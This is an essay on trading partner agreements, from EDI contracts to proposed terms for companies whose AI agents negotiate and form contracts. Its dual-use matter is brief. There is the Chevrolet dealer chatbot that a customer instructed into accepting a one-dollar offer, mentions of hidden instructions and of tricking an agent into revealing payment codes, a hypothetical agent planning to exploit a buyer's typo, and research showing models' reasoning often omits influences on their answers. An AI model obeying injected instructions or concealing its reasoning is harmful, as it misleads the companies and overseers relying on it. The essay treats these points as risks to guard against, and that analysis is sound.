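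*Electronic data interchange* (1991), a report by the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, describes two ways the agreements block this argument. Under the "definition strategy", the companies agree that their electronic documents count as signed writings. Under the "waiver strategy", they promise not to make the argument. The ABA agreement uses both. It also states that the companies' use of EDI is evidence of how they do business together, so a court that rejects the definition has another reason to uphold the contract.

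European companies give up less under their model agreement. They waive the right to contest a contract "on the sole ground that it was effected by EDI". A company can still object, for instance, that the other side deceived it or that the contract was illegal.

These clauses could not change what the tax authorities required companies to keep on paper. According to UNCITRAL's secretariat, legal writers in at least one civil law country also doubted that a contract could redefine an "original" document if a statute already defined the term. Later statutes on electronic contracts removed much of the need for these clauses.

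### Many agreements and few court cases

By 1991 there were many model agreements, and UNCITRAL's secretariat compared 12 agreements and sets of guidelines. Seven were for national use, in Britain, the United States, France, New Zealand, Canada, Quebec and South Africa. The others were international, and some covered only one subject, such as customs or electronic bills of lading. Most drew on a common set of rules from the International Chamber of Commerce, but the secretariat found that the models were often incomplete, incompatible with one another and too dependent on national law for international use.

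Courts had tested very little of this. A French government study and the ABA's report both found few cases about EDI. UNCITRAL's secretariat suggested that most users had long-term relationships and saw litigation as a wasteful way to settle a dispute. According to the ABA's report, users also considered courts too unpredictable. Companies that expected to keep trading with each other had good reason to fix a wrong order by telephone, whatever their agreement provided. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that the clauses were legally sound.

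The secretariat's more basic concern was that a contract binds only those who agree to it. Trading partner agreements suited closed networks, whose members had all signed, but could not govern dealings with outsiders. For example, a trader can sell cargo at sea by handing over a paper bill of lading, and whoever holds the paper can claim the goods. An electronic replacement based on a contract fails if the next buyer has not joined that contract. The secretariat saw contracts as a first step that would help lawmakers understand which rules they needed.

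A UN working party had decided to produce a single international agreement by 1995. It met the deadline in March of that year with Recommendation 26, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe issued as *The commercial use of interchange agreements for electronic data interchange* (1995). The recommendation endorsed a model agreement, asked governments to promote it, and asked public bodies to consider its terms when they designed their own EDI systems. A successor body, UN/CEFACT (2000), proposed a contractual model for electronic commerce more generally because it thought contracts could still deal with some questions better than the emerging legislation.

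The gas industry's agreement shows how such agreements can last. NAESB's predecessor adopted it in 1998. According to NAESB's manual, a 2009 update moved the technical information to a separate worksheet, which should let companies change an address or a key without amending the legal text. The 2009 version is still the latest listed in NAESB's *WGQ Contracts Standards and Models*, with a minor correction from 2015.

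The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supports the technical side of this arrangement by making many of NAESB's standards binding on interstate pipelines. The latest revisions, in FERC's *Standards for Business Practices of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and make it easier to get public data during extreme cold and other emergencies. But FERC (2024) left NAESB's optional model contracts out of its rule on the main package of standards, so companies arrange their own contracts.

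### What it cost to join

Nobody seems to have counted how many companies signed trading partner agreements. Surveys measured EDI use instead, and a company could use EDI without signing a separate agreement. In a 1998 survey on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 51.6% of enterprises with at least 2,000 employees used EDI, compared with 20.4% of those with 100 to 299.

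Reliable figures on what it cost a small supplier to join are scarce too, but the agreements indicate where the costs arose. Under the ABA agreement, each company pays for its own equipment, software, network and testing. This is harder on a supplier with one EDI customer, which has to recover the cost from far fewer orders than a retailer with hundreds of suppliers.

Trading partners agreed on many technical and legal details in writing. The early NAESB agreement has a separate exhibit for each type of document, with 17 rows to fill in for details such as network addresses, passwords and the time allowed for a reply. Further pages cover encryption, data retention and limits on damages. The energy company Enbridge still requires a partner to sign NAESB's agreement and an exhibit before communications setup or testing begins. The partner must also complete a worksheet with its contacts, encryption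 keys and document types.

Testing added to the work. According to the European Commission's commentary, partners usually sent each message both electronically and on paper until the test had gone well. They might have to test again after changing their systems. UNCITRAL's secretariat noted that a prompt acknowledgement cost very little, checking that a message had arrived intact cost more, and encryption that also confirmed the sender's identity cost more still. It advised companies to choose security checks in proportion to the messages they exchanged.

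These costs gave large customers an advantage, because a supplier that had already paid to connect would be reluctant to lose the connection. The French study warned that agreements should not shift the balance of power further against the weaker party. According to UNCITRAL's secretariat, a similar concern in the ABA's report strongly influenced its model agreement. The equal duties in that agreement are consistent with this concern. But a large retailer could still fill in the appendix itself, choose the terms of sale and require suppliers to accept the result as a condition of doing business.

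A published model agreement offered modest help. The European Commission wanted its model to save companies, especially small ones, from drafting their own agreements. A small supplier could also compare a customer's draft with the model to see what the customer had changed.

### Agreements that computers could read

Standards bodies tried to automate some of this preparation. In 1999, UN/CEFACT, which also maintains EDIFACT, and the data standards consortium OASIS launched a project called ebXML. It produced standards for exchanging business messages over the internet, one of which replaced the technical part of a trading partner agreement with computer-readable files.

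Each company first publishes a *collaboration protocol profile*. This file lists the business processes its system supports, the role it can play in each, its internet addresses, and the security and message protocols it accepts. Software can compare two profiles and draft a *collaboration protocol agreement* from what they have in common. If the shops can send messages by email or over the web but the manufacturer accepts only the web, the draft specifies the web. Once both companies approve the agreement, they load it into their systems, which use it to set addresses, keys and the number of times to resend a lost message.

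Matching profiles did not always produce a complete agreement. The two companies might share several options or want different time limits, and someone had to choose. The files also left out warranties, liability and other legal terms. Companies could connect their computers faster, but they still needed an ordinary contract to settle those terms in advance. Some organisations used ebXML, including England's National Health Service, but it did not displace EDI in ordinary trade.

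Feature matching in the Universal Commerce Protocol uses much of the same idea. The protocol compares profiles on each request, whereas ebXML creates a lasting agreement with an identifier. Every message cites that identifier, so both companies can later establish which settings applied. The agreement can also have an end date and a maximum number of exchanges, which would both be useful for software that can negotiate thousands of times a day.

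### An agreement for companies that use AI agents

No standard contract is in wide use between companies that trade through AI agents, so we have to infer from the EDI models what one should contain. Suppose the shops and the manufacturer each have an AI agent. The agents negotiate in ordinary language, and the shops' agent then sends an order with fixed fields.

The companies could keep much of the security section, including digital signatures and a telephone call to confirm the keys. They could also adapt the European waiver and promise not to contest a contract solely because AI agents made it. A company could still argue that there had been a mistake or that the other agent had lied.

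Companies whose AI agents form contracts have more reason to negotiate the background terms in advance, the first of the ABA's three options. If they instead attached conflicting forms, they would have to reconcile two sets of terms with whatever their agents had written to each other. Agreed terms would also leave the agents fewer subjects to bargain over and fewer chances to make an unusual promise.

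The list of permitted documents would need the largest change. EDI partners could limit their exchanges by listing document types, but a conversation between AI agents can cover anything. Companies using agents could list permitted subjects instead. Agents might settle price, quantity and delivery dates, while people would have to approve warranties or exclusive deals. The companies could also agree that only the final order and its reply are binding.

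If applied broadly, the ABA's exception for justified reliance would then make much of the conversation binding again. For example, if the manufacturer's agent promises to take back unsold pencils, and the shops order more because of it, the shops have relied on a statement outside the order. Deleting the exception, as the gas industry did, would be harsh on the shops if the order had no place to record the promise.

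A better solution would be to add a field for special terms to the order. Both companies would agree not to rely on any promise left out of that field, and the seller's reply would repeat the terms so that the buyer's system could check them. This agreement would not excuse fraud, and a court might still look at the conversation to interpret an unclear term. The companies would also have to follow their own rule. If the manufacturer regularly honoured promises made only in the conversation, the shops could argue that the companies had changed their practice. Regular use could give effect to an unlisted EDI document in much the same way.

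**The clause on networks should cover AI suppliers.** Unlike a value-added network, which carries messages that others wrote, a language model composes them. Each company could accept responsibility for the model and agent software it chose, whoever supplies them. The European rule on imposed intermediaries would be especially valuable. Under that rule, a retailer that required its suppliers to negotiate through a particular chatbot would bear the direct damage the chatbot caused.

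**Testing should continue after the agents go live.** The companies could begin with a trial in which people approve every deal, as EDI partners first ran electronic and paper documents side by side. A successful trial would provide less assurance than an EDI test, because a language model can respond differently in the next conversation. The companies could keep checking a sample of deals, and give notice before switching models or changing what an agent can do. Thirty days' notice, which the ABA agreement requires for a change of network, may be impractical if a supplier updates its model more than once a month.

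**Agents should not be able to change the agreement.** The ABA agreement lets companies amend it with signed electronic documents, and its commentary mentions free-text messages as suitable. If AI agents could make such amendments, one agent could persuade another to remove a safeguard. The 2005 gas agreement is a useful precedent because a company cannot terminate it with a notice sent by EDI. The shops and the manufacturer could require a named person at each company to sign any amendment.

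Companies that use AI agents would also need some new clauses. Since an AI agent can mistake content for instructions, each company could promise not to send hidden instructions or messages that falsely appear to come from the other agent's own company. Ordinary persuasion would have to remain allowed, and the line between persuasion and the banned messages will not always be clear. The companies should therefore also have to protect their own agents, as the ABA's security clause requires them to protect their own systems. They could also adopt a duty from the gas industry, where a set of standards that FERC made binding requires companies to fix known vulnerabilities as soon as reasonably practicable, in coordination with their trading partners.

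Companies that use AI agents to form contracts also need a new default for confidentiality. Under the ABA agreement, nothing the companies exchange is confidential unless they agree otherwise or the law requires it. That may suit an order for pencils, but an AI agent might reveal a planned product or the highest price its company would pay. The companies could agree to treat their agents' conversations as confidential, to limit what an AI supplier may do with them, and not to use prices disclosed by accident. The last promise would be hard to enforce, so each company would be wise to keep such information from its agent if the agent can negotiate without it.

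Finally, a person at either company should be able to stop its agent from making new deals immediately. The gas agreement requires 30 days' notice of termination and the European model requires a month, and an agent could place many bad orders in that time. Contracts already made would remain in place until the companies resolved any dispute about them. Daily caps on the number and total value of orders would limit the damage until someone noticed the problem.

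Negotiating all this could be worthwhile for two companies that trade every week, but probably not for a supplier with hundreds of occasional customers. Such a supplier would have more use for common terms that a whole group accepts. The European Commission designed its 1994 model agreement so that either two companies or an entire community of users could adopt it.

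## When do automated messages become a contract, and what proves its terms?

Two companies can agree on a message format, sign a trading partner agreement and still disagree about whether a particular exchange created a contract. The manufacturer's computer may have received the order for pencils without any person or program accepting it. EDI partners dealt with this by separating three events that people often treat as one: a message arrives, the receiver confirms that it arrived in good order, and the receiver agrees to it.

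### Receipt, acknowledgement and acceptance

Under the ABA agreement, each company names a "Receipt Computer", and a document creates no obligation until it is accessible there. The computer can be a mainframe, a terminal on a billing supervisor's desk or a machine that belongs to the network provider. Nobody has to look at the document, which the commentary compares to a letter in an unopened envelope.

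This rule departs from the "mailbox rule" of English and American law, under which an acceptance usually takes effect when the sender posts it, even if it gets lost. The ABA drafters thought sending a message should not be enough in EDI, because the sender can easily find out whether it arrived.

The receiving company must then promptly return a functional acknowledgement, the automatic reply that covers only the message's format and identifies any required parts that are missing or malformed. The acknowledgement is also conclusive evidence of receipt, so the manufacturer could not acknowledge an order and later deny receiving it.

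The third step is the acceptance document. The companies can specify in the appendix that an order creates no obligation until the buyer receives a particular reply. They might choose a purchase order acknowledgement, which confirms the terms, or a shipping notice. The seller's computer can send the reply automatically, or the seller can require a person to approve it first.

The ABA commentary illustrates these rules with six examples, which can be applied to the pencils. Suppose the appendix names the purchase order acknowledgement as the acceptance document, but the manufacturer's computer answers the shops' order with only a functional acknowledgement. There is no contract, so the manufacturer can sell the pencils to someone else. If the computer had not returned even the functional acknowledgement, there would still be no contract, but the manufacturer would owe the shops for any loss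 that its silence caused.

The acceptance must also reach the shops' computer while the order is open. If the order is open for ten days and the acceptance arrives on the eleventh, it is too late, even if the manufacturer sent it on the tenth. The shops can still withdraw the order while an acceptance is waiting at the manufacturer's network provider, as long as the withdrawal reaches the manufacturer before the acceptance reaches the shops.

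In the last example, the order arrives without a price. The manufacturer reports the gap in its functional acknowledgement but still sends an acceptance document. The acceptance creates a contract even though the order was incomplete, and the Uniform Commercial Code supplies a reasonable price. A functional acknowledgement alone binds neither company, even when the order is complete.

### The European acknowledgement

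The European Commission's model agreement gives the acknowledgement a larger role by requiring the receiver to check the message's semantics, or meaning, as well as its syntax. A syntax check might confirm that the quantity field contains a number, while a semantic check might confirm that the item code refers to a real product. The model does not define how far the semantic check has to go, so partners would need to settle that in their technical annex.

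An acknowledgement is necessary only if the sender requests one or the annex requires one. The receiver then has one business day to send it, unless the partners choose another limit, and must not act on the message until it has done so. If no acknowledgement arrives by the deadline, the sender can notify the receiver and treat the message as void. Under the ABA agreement, by contrast, a missing acknowledgement can make the receiver liable for damages but does not change the legal effect of the original message.

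The European rule helps the shops because, if they order pencils for an exam and hear nothing by the next day, they can cancel and buy elsewhere. It also makes the order without a price less likely to become a contract by accident, because a receiver that detects an error has to wait for the sender's instructions.

Even the more demanding European check doesn't amount to agreement. The commentary lists several levels of acknowledgement, from a network's automatic notice of delivery to a reply that accepts the content, and warns that people often confuse them. Under the European model agreement, a contract forms only when an acceptance message reaches the computer system of the company that made the offer. UNCITRAL's secretariat also wrote, in its comparison of model agreements, that an acknowledgement of receipt is "never to be confused" with a decision to agree.

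### A tracking number for 1,000 vials

A US federal court applied the same distinction in *Corinthian Pharmaceutical v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), where the parties had no trading partner agreement. Lederle made a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Product liability lawsuits had made insurance hard to get, so Lederle decided to raise the price to $171 a vial from May 20, 1986. Corinthian, a distributor, learned of the increase the day before and immediately ordered 1,000 vials. Its largest order from Lederle between 1985 and early 1986 had been for 100 vials.

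Corinthian placed the order through Lederle's automated telephone system, and the computer gave it a tracking number. Corinthian also sent written confirmations that stated a price of $64.32 a vial. Two weeks later, Lederle shipped 50 vials at that price, with a letter explaining that the other 950 would cost $171 each and that Corinthian could cancel them. Corinthian sued to get the 950 vials at the old price, which would have saved it about $101,000.

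The court ruled for Lederle. Lederle's price lists were only invitations to make an offer, so Corinthian's order was the first offer. Issuing a tracking number did not accept that offer, because it was an "automated, ministerial act". Shipping goods can be an acceptance under the Uniform Commercial Code, but Lederle had sent a twentieth of the order and explained that this was a favour, so the court treated the shipment as a counter-offer.

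The ruling leaves open the possibility that a computer can accept an offer. The court's reasoning depends more on what the tracking number communicated than on the fact that a machine issued it. The court supported its ruling with earlier cases in which a seller had merely logged an order or confirmed its receipt. If the telephone system had replied "1,000 vials confirmed at $64.32", Corinthian would have had a much better argument that its order had been accepted. Without an acceptance document, the court had to examine the price lists, an internal memo, a letter, a tracking number and a shipment to find out whether any of them completed a contract.

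### When the acceptance is a thumbs-up

People who negotiate by text message seldom separate receipt from agreement, and two recent disputes show how courts fill the gap.

On March 26, 2021, a grain buyer in Saskatchewan sent a farming company a photo of a signed contract for flax and wrote, "Please confirm flax contract." One of the company's owners replied with a thumbs-up emoji, according to CTV News' *Appeal dismissed in Sask. 'thumbs up' emoji case*. The 87 tonnes of flax never arrived. The owner argued that the emoji meant only that he had received the contract. In EDI terms, he was arguing that he had sent a functional acknowledgement and the buyer had read it as an acceptance document.

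The trial judge found a contract, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision two to one. McCarthy Tétrault's *Is an Emoji a Signature?* (2024) explains that the majority relied heavily on the parties' history of making contracts informally by text. In July 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal (docket for *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025). An AI agent dealing with a seller for the first time has no such history to show what its thumbs-up means.

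The English case *Jaevee Homes Limited v Steve Fincham* (2025) concerned the demolition of a former nightclub in Norwich. Fincham, a contractor, quoted £256,000 and later lowered his price to £248,000. On May 17, 2023, he asked the developer's chief executive on WhatsApp whether the job was his. The executive asked whether he could start on Monday. Fincham replied that he could start on the scaffolding and asked again whether the job was his. That evening the executive wrote "Yes" and, nine seconds later, "Monthly applications". When Fincham asked if that meant payment 28 or 30 days after each invoice, the executive replied "Ok".

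Nine days later, the developer emailed a formal subcontract with detailed rules on payment. The two sides then disputed four invoices that Fincham had sent in seven weeks. The subcontract allowed him to claim only once a month and required him to send each claim to a particular email address. Those rules would not apply if the WhatsApp messages had already made the contract.

The judge held that the WhatsApp messages, "whilst informal, evidenced and constituted a concluded contract", according to SCL's *High Court rules that exchange of WhatsApp messages formed a contract* (2025). In them, the parties agreed on the work, the fee and the payment terms. They did not need to agree on a start date or duration. The developer's failure to say which company was hiring Fincham did not prevent a contract either, even though its chief executive had been emailing him from another firm's address.

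Even with a complete, time-stamped record, it was hard to identify one message as the acceptance. The "Yes" answered Fincham's question, but the judge treated the contract as complete only after the messages about payment that followed within six minutes. The case would have been much harder to decide if either side had withdrawn during those minutes.

### Promises from chatbots

In December 2023, a customer named Chris Bakke instructed the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything a customer wrote and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, and asked if they had a deal. The chatbot replied that they did. The dealer took the chatbot offline and did not sell him the car.

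Although the exchange had the form of an offer and an acceptance, under the objective test a reasonable person in Bakke's position would not have thought the dealer meant to sell the car for a dollar, especially since Bakke had dictated the dealer's reply. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, by contrast, the buyer won partly because $50,000 was a believable price for the farm.

A deal at a believable price is harder to dismiss. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reported that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), apparently about the same dispute, describes a customer who thought he was bargaining with a human.

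A dealer can usually withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it. After that, the dealer would need another reason to get out of the contract, such as a mistake that the customer should have noticed or a condition that a manager must approve the price. American sales law can also make a merchant's written offer irrevocable for a time if the merchant signed it and promised to keep it open. If a chatbot writes "this price is good for seven days", the parties could therefore dispute whether the dealer signed the message, as well as whether the customer accepted the offer.

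A Chinese court has held that a chatbot's promise to pay a user was not binding. In June 2025, the user asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the system promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court held that an AI system has no legal status of its own and cannot make a binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on the company's behalf. The court dismissed the case in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

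The second part of that reasoning probably matters more for trade. A company that offers a general question-answering service has not asked it to promise users money, but a manufacturer that sets up an agent to sell pencils has asked it to make deals. In the United States, McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) also says that a chatbot is not a separate contracting party, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it and so its user can be bound.

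Even without finding a contract, courts may also hold a company responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for false statements by its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In California, a federal magistrate judge rejected a claim over assurances from the customer service chatbot of Substack, a publishing platform. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) notes that the claim failed on its particular facts, so a claim on different facts might succeed.

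All these cases had a person on at least one side. When two AI agents negotiate, there may be no one who can testify about how they understood a message at the time.

### One conversation, four possible contracts

Suppose the shops' agent asks the manufacturer's agent for 20,000 pencils at 22 cents each, delivered by December 8. The manufacturer's agent replies, "We can do 22 cents if you take 24,000. December 8 works." The shops' agent writes, "24,000 is fine. We'd want to return any unopened boxes in June." The manufacturer's agent answers, "Understood. I'll reserve the stock now." The shops' agent ends with, "Great, thanks. Go ahead."

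Both agents could reasonably report to their companies that they have a deal. But the companies may not have the same deal, or any deal, depending on which message a court treats as the acceptance:

| Acceptance | Why it might count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "24,000 is fine" | It agrees to the manufacturer's counter-offer, and the sentence about returns only proposes an extra term | A contract for 24,000 pencils, with a doubtful right to return them |
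| "Understood. I'll reserve the stock now" | The request for returns was a new counter-offer, and "understood" agrees to it | A contract that includes the right to return unopened boxes |
| "Great, thanks. Go ahead" | The manufacturer had only offered to hold the stock until the shops decided | A contract formed later, with the returns still in doubt |
| None of them | Both agents expected a formal order to follow | No contract |

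The word "Understood" causes most of the trouble because it is ambiguous in the same way as the thumbs-up. It could mean "we agree to take back the boxes" or only "we have received your request".

The time of acceptance matters if another seller offers pencils at 18 cents just before the last message. The shops could still withdraw under the third reading, but not under the first. The Uniform Commercial Code lets a court find a contract even if nobody can identify when it began, so the uncertainty would not necessarily prevent a contract, but the court would still have to decide who has to keep the unsold pencils.

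Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* describes how assent to a purchase can be spread across the user's first instruction and standing settings, the agent's actions, the seller's display of its terms and the approval of the payment. The article notes that it is harder to know what contract formed when it is unclear which of these steps had legal significance.

### A message that means yes

The companies can avoid the problem by adapting the acceptance document. They agree in advance that the conversation is only negotiation and that a contract forms when one side sends a *commit message* in reply to a complete written offer. The end of the pencil negotiation might then look like this:

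```
OFFER P-318, version 3
From: Pencilco    To: School Shops
Open until: 2026-12-01 17:00 UTC
Item: HB2, single pencils    Quantity: 24,000
Price: USD 0.22 each    Total: USD 5,280.00
Deliver to: Elm Road, by 2026-12-08
Special terms: buyer may return unopened boxes until 2027-06-30

COMMIT to offer P-318, version 3
Offer fingerprint: 7c41e09a...
Signed: School Shops
```

The fingerprint is a value that the shops' software calculates from the text of the offer. If even one character of the offer changes, the fingerprint will almost certainly change, so the manufacturer can check that both sides have the same version. A commit message has no space for new terms, so if the shops want to keep the right to return boxes until August, they have to ask for version 4.

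Under this rule, "24,000 is fine" and "understood" don't create a contract, and "go ahead" is only an instruction to the other agent to prepare the offer. If the manufacturer's agent leaves out the right to return boxes, the shops' software can catch the omission by comparing the offer with its own notes before committing. The companies should also specify which computer must receive the commit message and by when, as the ABA agreement does. An automatic receipt would still be useful, but it would have its own name and wouldn't bind anyone.

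EDI offers a precedent for separating messages that can form a contract from the rest of the conversation. UNCITRAL's secretariat found that few model agreements dealt with offer and acceptance, but one from the EDI Council of Canada did. Under that agreement, companies could send each other promotions, prices and product news without unintended legal effects, because only data in the required technical form could become an offer or acceptance.

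A company can do part of this on its own. Its agent could begin by stating that the company will be bound only by a signed commit message, since the person who makes an offer can generally decide how the other side may accept it. English negotiators have long used the phrase "subject to contract" for a similar purpose. The Norwich developer might have avoided its dispute by including that phrase in its messages.

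The rule can still fail if the companies ignore it. If the manufacturer ships the pencils without a commit message and the shops sell them, a court will probably find a contract from their conduct. Software should therefore block delivery and payment until a valid commit message is on file. A warehouse system can easily check for one, and the check doesn't depend on how a language model interprets "go ahead".

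### Proving what the computers sent

Either side of a contract may have to prove its terms. When companies traded on paper, both had copies of a signed order. EDI partners needed records that a court would accept and that neither side could easily alter.

Almost all the models that UNCITRAL's secretariat compared required a log of messages. Under the European Commission's agreement, each company keeps a complete, chronological record for at least three years after the transaction, or longer if national law requires it. At the time, most member states required longer, often seven or ten years. The sender stores each message in the format it was sent in, and the receiver stores it in the format it arrived in, before any software translates it. The commentary explains that this is because a digital signature can be verified only against the message as transmitted.

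Companies must also be able to convert the stored data into a form people can read. Because the EDIFACT standards kept changing, the commentary advised companies to keep access to the code directories and software that applied when they sent the message. Without the definition of code 21, for example, a company could not interpret the saved segment `QTY+21:200`.

The agreements also dealt with whether a court would consider the log as evidence. *Harmonised Global Interchange?* (Heinrich, 1995) reports that courts in some common law countries required costly testimony about the reliability of every computer component before they would examine a message. The ABA agreement's waiver of objections that messages are not on paper also applies to evidence in court. The Canadian agreement goes further by making a certified log initial proof of its own accuracy, which the other side can try to rebut.

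A court that admits a log must still decide how much weight to give it. Under the draft UN model law that Heinrich describes, the weight of an electronic record depended on how reliably it had been created, stored and sent. The ABA commentary adds a useful incentive to protect records, because a company that fails to do so would probably lose the right to argue that its records are better than its partner's.

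### What an AI agent's log should contain

An EDI log could consist mostly of messages, because anyone with the right codebook could work out what a message meant and which rule had produced it. An AI agent's messages are easier to read but harder to explain. A company that wants to prove both what its agent agreed to and how that happened should keep more:

| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
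| Every message as sent or received, with its time and signature | Which offers were open and which one the commit message accepted |
| The user's instructions, spending limits and standing instructions to the model | What the company had allowed the agent to do |
| The model's exact version and settings, and the version of the surrounding software | Which system wrote the message |
| Prices, stock levels and web pages that the agent consulted | Why it quoted a price, or whether a page contained hidden instructions |
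| Approvals and changes by people | Who knew about the deal, and when |

Log entries should be hard to alter. Software can include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so that if someone changes an old message, the later fingerprints no longer match. If the two companies also exchange fingerprints of their logs when they commit, neither can later change its record of the negotiation undetected. Ivy Liang advises AI providers to also keep incident logs and dated versions of their terms and user warnings, since a court may ask what a user saw on a particular day.

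The European advice to keep the old software is hard to follow with AI agents. Many companies use a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the provider may change or retire the model within the three years. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can save a copy, which is an advantage if it expects disputes.

The same model may not produce the same message again, even with the randomness in its choice of words turned off. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server often processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the calculations. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the message may then differ too.

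In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations to keep their order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone who controls the model and the software that runs it can therefore make it repeat its answers exactly, but a company that rents access to a model usually lacks that control.

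Rerunning the negotiation could not replace the log, because it would show what the model writes now rather than what the agent sent at the time. Hundreds of reruns could still help with other questions, such as whether an unauthorised promise was a rare accident or something the company should have caught in testing.

### Should private reasoning count?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the manufacturer's agent wrote "Understood" to the shops, its reasoning might include "they want returns, but I won't agree to that". The manufacturer would want to show that reasoning to the court.

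The model's notes should not do much to help the company escape the contract. Under the objective test, the court asks what the shops could reasonably have understood, and they never saw the notes. A human sales manager could not escape a contract by producing a diary entry with the same thought. Giving more weight to a model's notes would let a company appear to be bound by a contract while keeping a private way out of it.

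An agent's private reasoning is more relevant when a legal rule depends on what a party knew. Suppose the shops' order contains an extra zero, and the manufacturer's agent writes in its reasoning that this is surely a typing error and that it should accept before anyone notices. The shops could use that text to argue that the manufacturer knew of the mistake, although a court would first have to decide whether a program's "knowledge" counts as its user's. The text might also support a claim that the agent deceived the shops.

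Courts already use chatbot records as evidence of what people intended. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a dispute over the sale of a video game company, in which the judge compared a chief executive's conversations with an AI system to his later actions. The records helped to establish his plans, and the court found that the buyer had breached the contract. But that evidence concerned a person who asked for advice and acted on it. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is the instructions its user gave it. Those are usually better evidence of what the user's company intended than anything the model wrote to itself.

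A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a court should not assume that nothing improper influenced a message just because the reasoning shows no bad motive.

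Companies may not have the full text of their systems' reasoning, because some providers give customers only a summary. Companies with the full text have an incentive to delete it, because it can reveal knowledge of a mistake. Trading partners could agree to keep whatever reasoning they receive for the same period as the rest of the log, and to use it only in disputes about mistake, deception or a security breach. The offer and the commit message would still determine the terms of an ordinary sale.

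## Can a contract bind someone who never saw it?

Contracts often bind people who have not read them. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette vending machine without reading the small print, and an English court held her to it. A contract can also form when one side has nobody present. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that a company makes an offer by setting up a ticket machine and a customer accepts by using it.

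In each case, though, someone had signed a form or installed a machine that always did the same thing. If the school shops' AI agent orders 24,000 pencils, the people at the shops may not know about the order, its terms or the seller, so a court needs a reason to treat the order as theirs.

Lawyers call this step attribution, a term they use for two different problems. One is deciding who sent an order when an impostor has used the shops' name. The other arises when everyone agrees that the shops' own software sent the order, but they dispute whether an order that no person approved counts as the shops' act.

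### Orders from impostors

Article 13 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), a text for countries to copy into their own statutes, covers impostors. An order is the shops' own if they, or someone with authority to act for them, sent it. The manufacturer can also treat an order as theirs when they had nothing to do with it, in either of two cases. The first is when the manufacturer properly applied a checking procedure that the shops had agreed to. The second is when the sender's relationship with the shops gave access to their way of identifying messages, as with a former employee who has a working password.

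The manufacturer loses this protection once the shops have warned it and it has had a reasonable time to react. If it relies on the former employee's access, it also loses protection when reasonable care would have exposed the fraud.

These rules can make the shops pay for pencils they never ordered. The UNCITRAL secretariat (2026) observes that article 13 allocates risk between the parties as well as identifying the sender. It thinks this might explain why few countries enacted the parts of the article that protect the recipient.

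The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, now law in every US state except New York, takes a simpler approach. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone relying on the record can prove this with any kind of evidence, including evidence that a security procedure worked. A valid password helps the manufacturer's case, but the shops can rebut it by proving that a thief used the password. Under UETA, they can then refuse the pencils, unless their trading partner agreement or some other law puts the loss on them.

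American banks have a stricter rule for payment orders, mainly those from business customers. It appears in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, and it works in steps:

1. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders.
2. A court decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. It considers the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.
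3. The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith, and that it followed both the procedure and any written limits the customer had set.
4. If the bank succeeds, the order counts as the customer's even if a thief sent it.
5. The customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not work for the customer in a relevant role, did not get into its systems, and did not get the codes from a source it controlled.

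Two cases show how much depends on the security procedure. In 2009, thieves with the right password and the right answers to security questions sent about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank recovered or blocked part of it, leaving a loss of about $345,000. The bank's software had scored the payments as unusually risky, but nobody was watching the scores. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a different appeals court ruled for the bank after thieves took $440,000. The customer had turned down the bank's offer of a control requiring two people to approve each payment.

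Article 4A gives both sides a reason to take care, because the bank has to offer good security to be protected and the customer takes a risk by refusing it. Contracts for goods have no equivalent general rule, so trading partners who want one have to write it into their agreement, as many EDI users did with their signature codes.

The last step could be very important to companies that let AI agents make payments. Under Article 4A, it does not matter how the thief obtained the codes or whether the customer was at fault. If someone tricks the shops' agent into revealing a payment code, the shops will probably bear the loss. They could argue that they did not control the source, because the agent ran on a software company's servers. The drafters finished their work in 1989 and did not have to consider that argument.

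### When a company's own software sent the order

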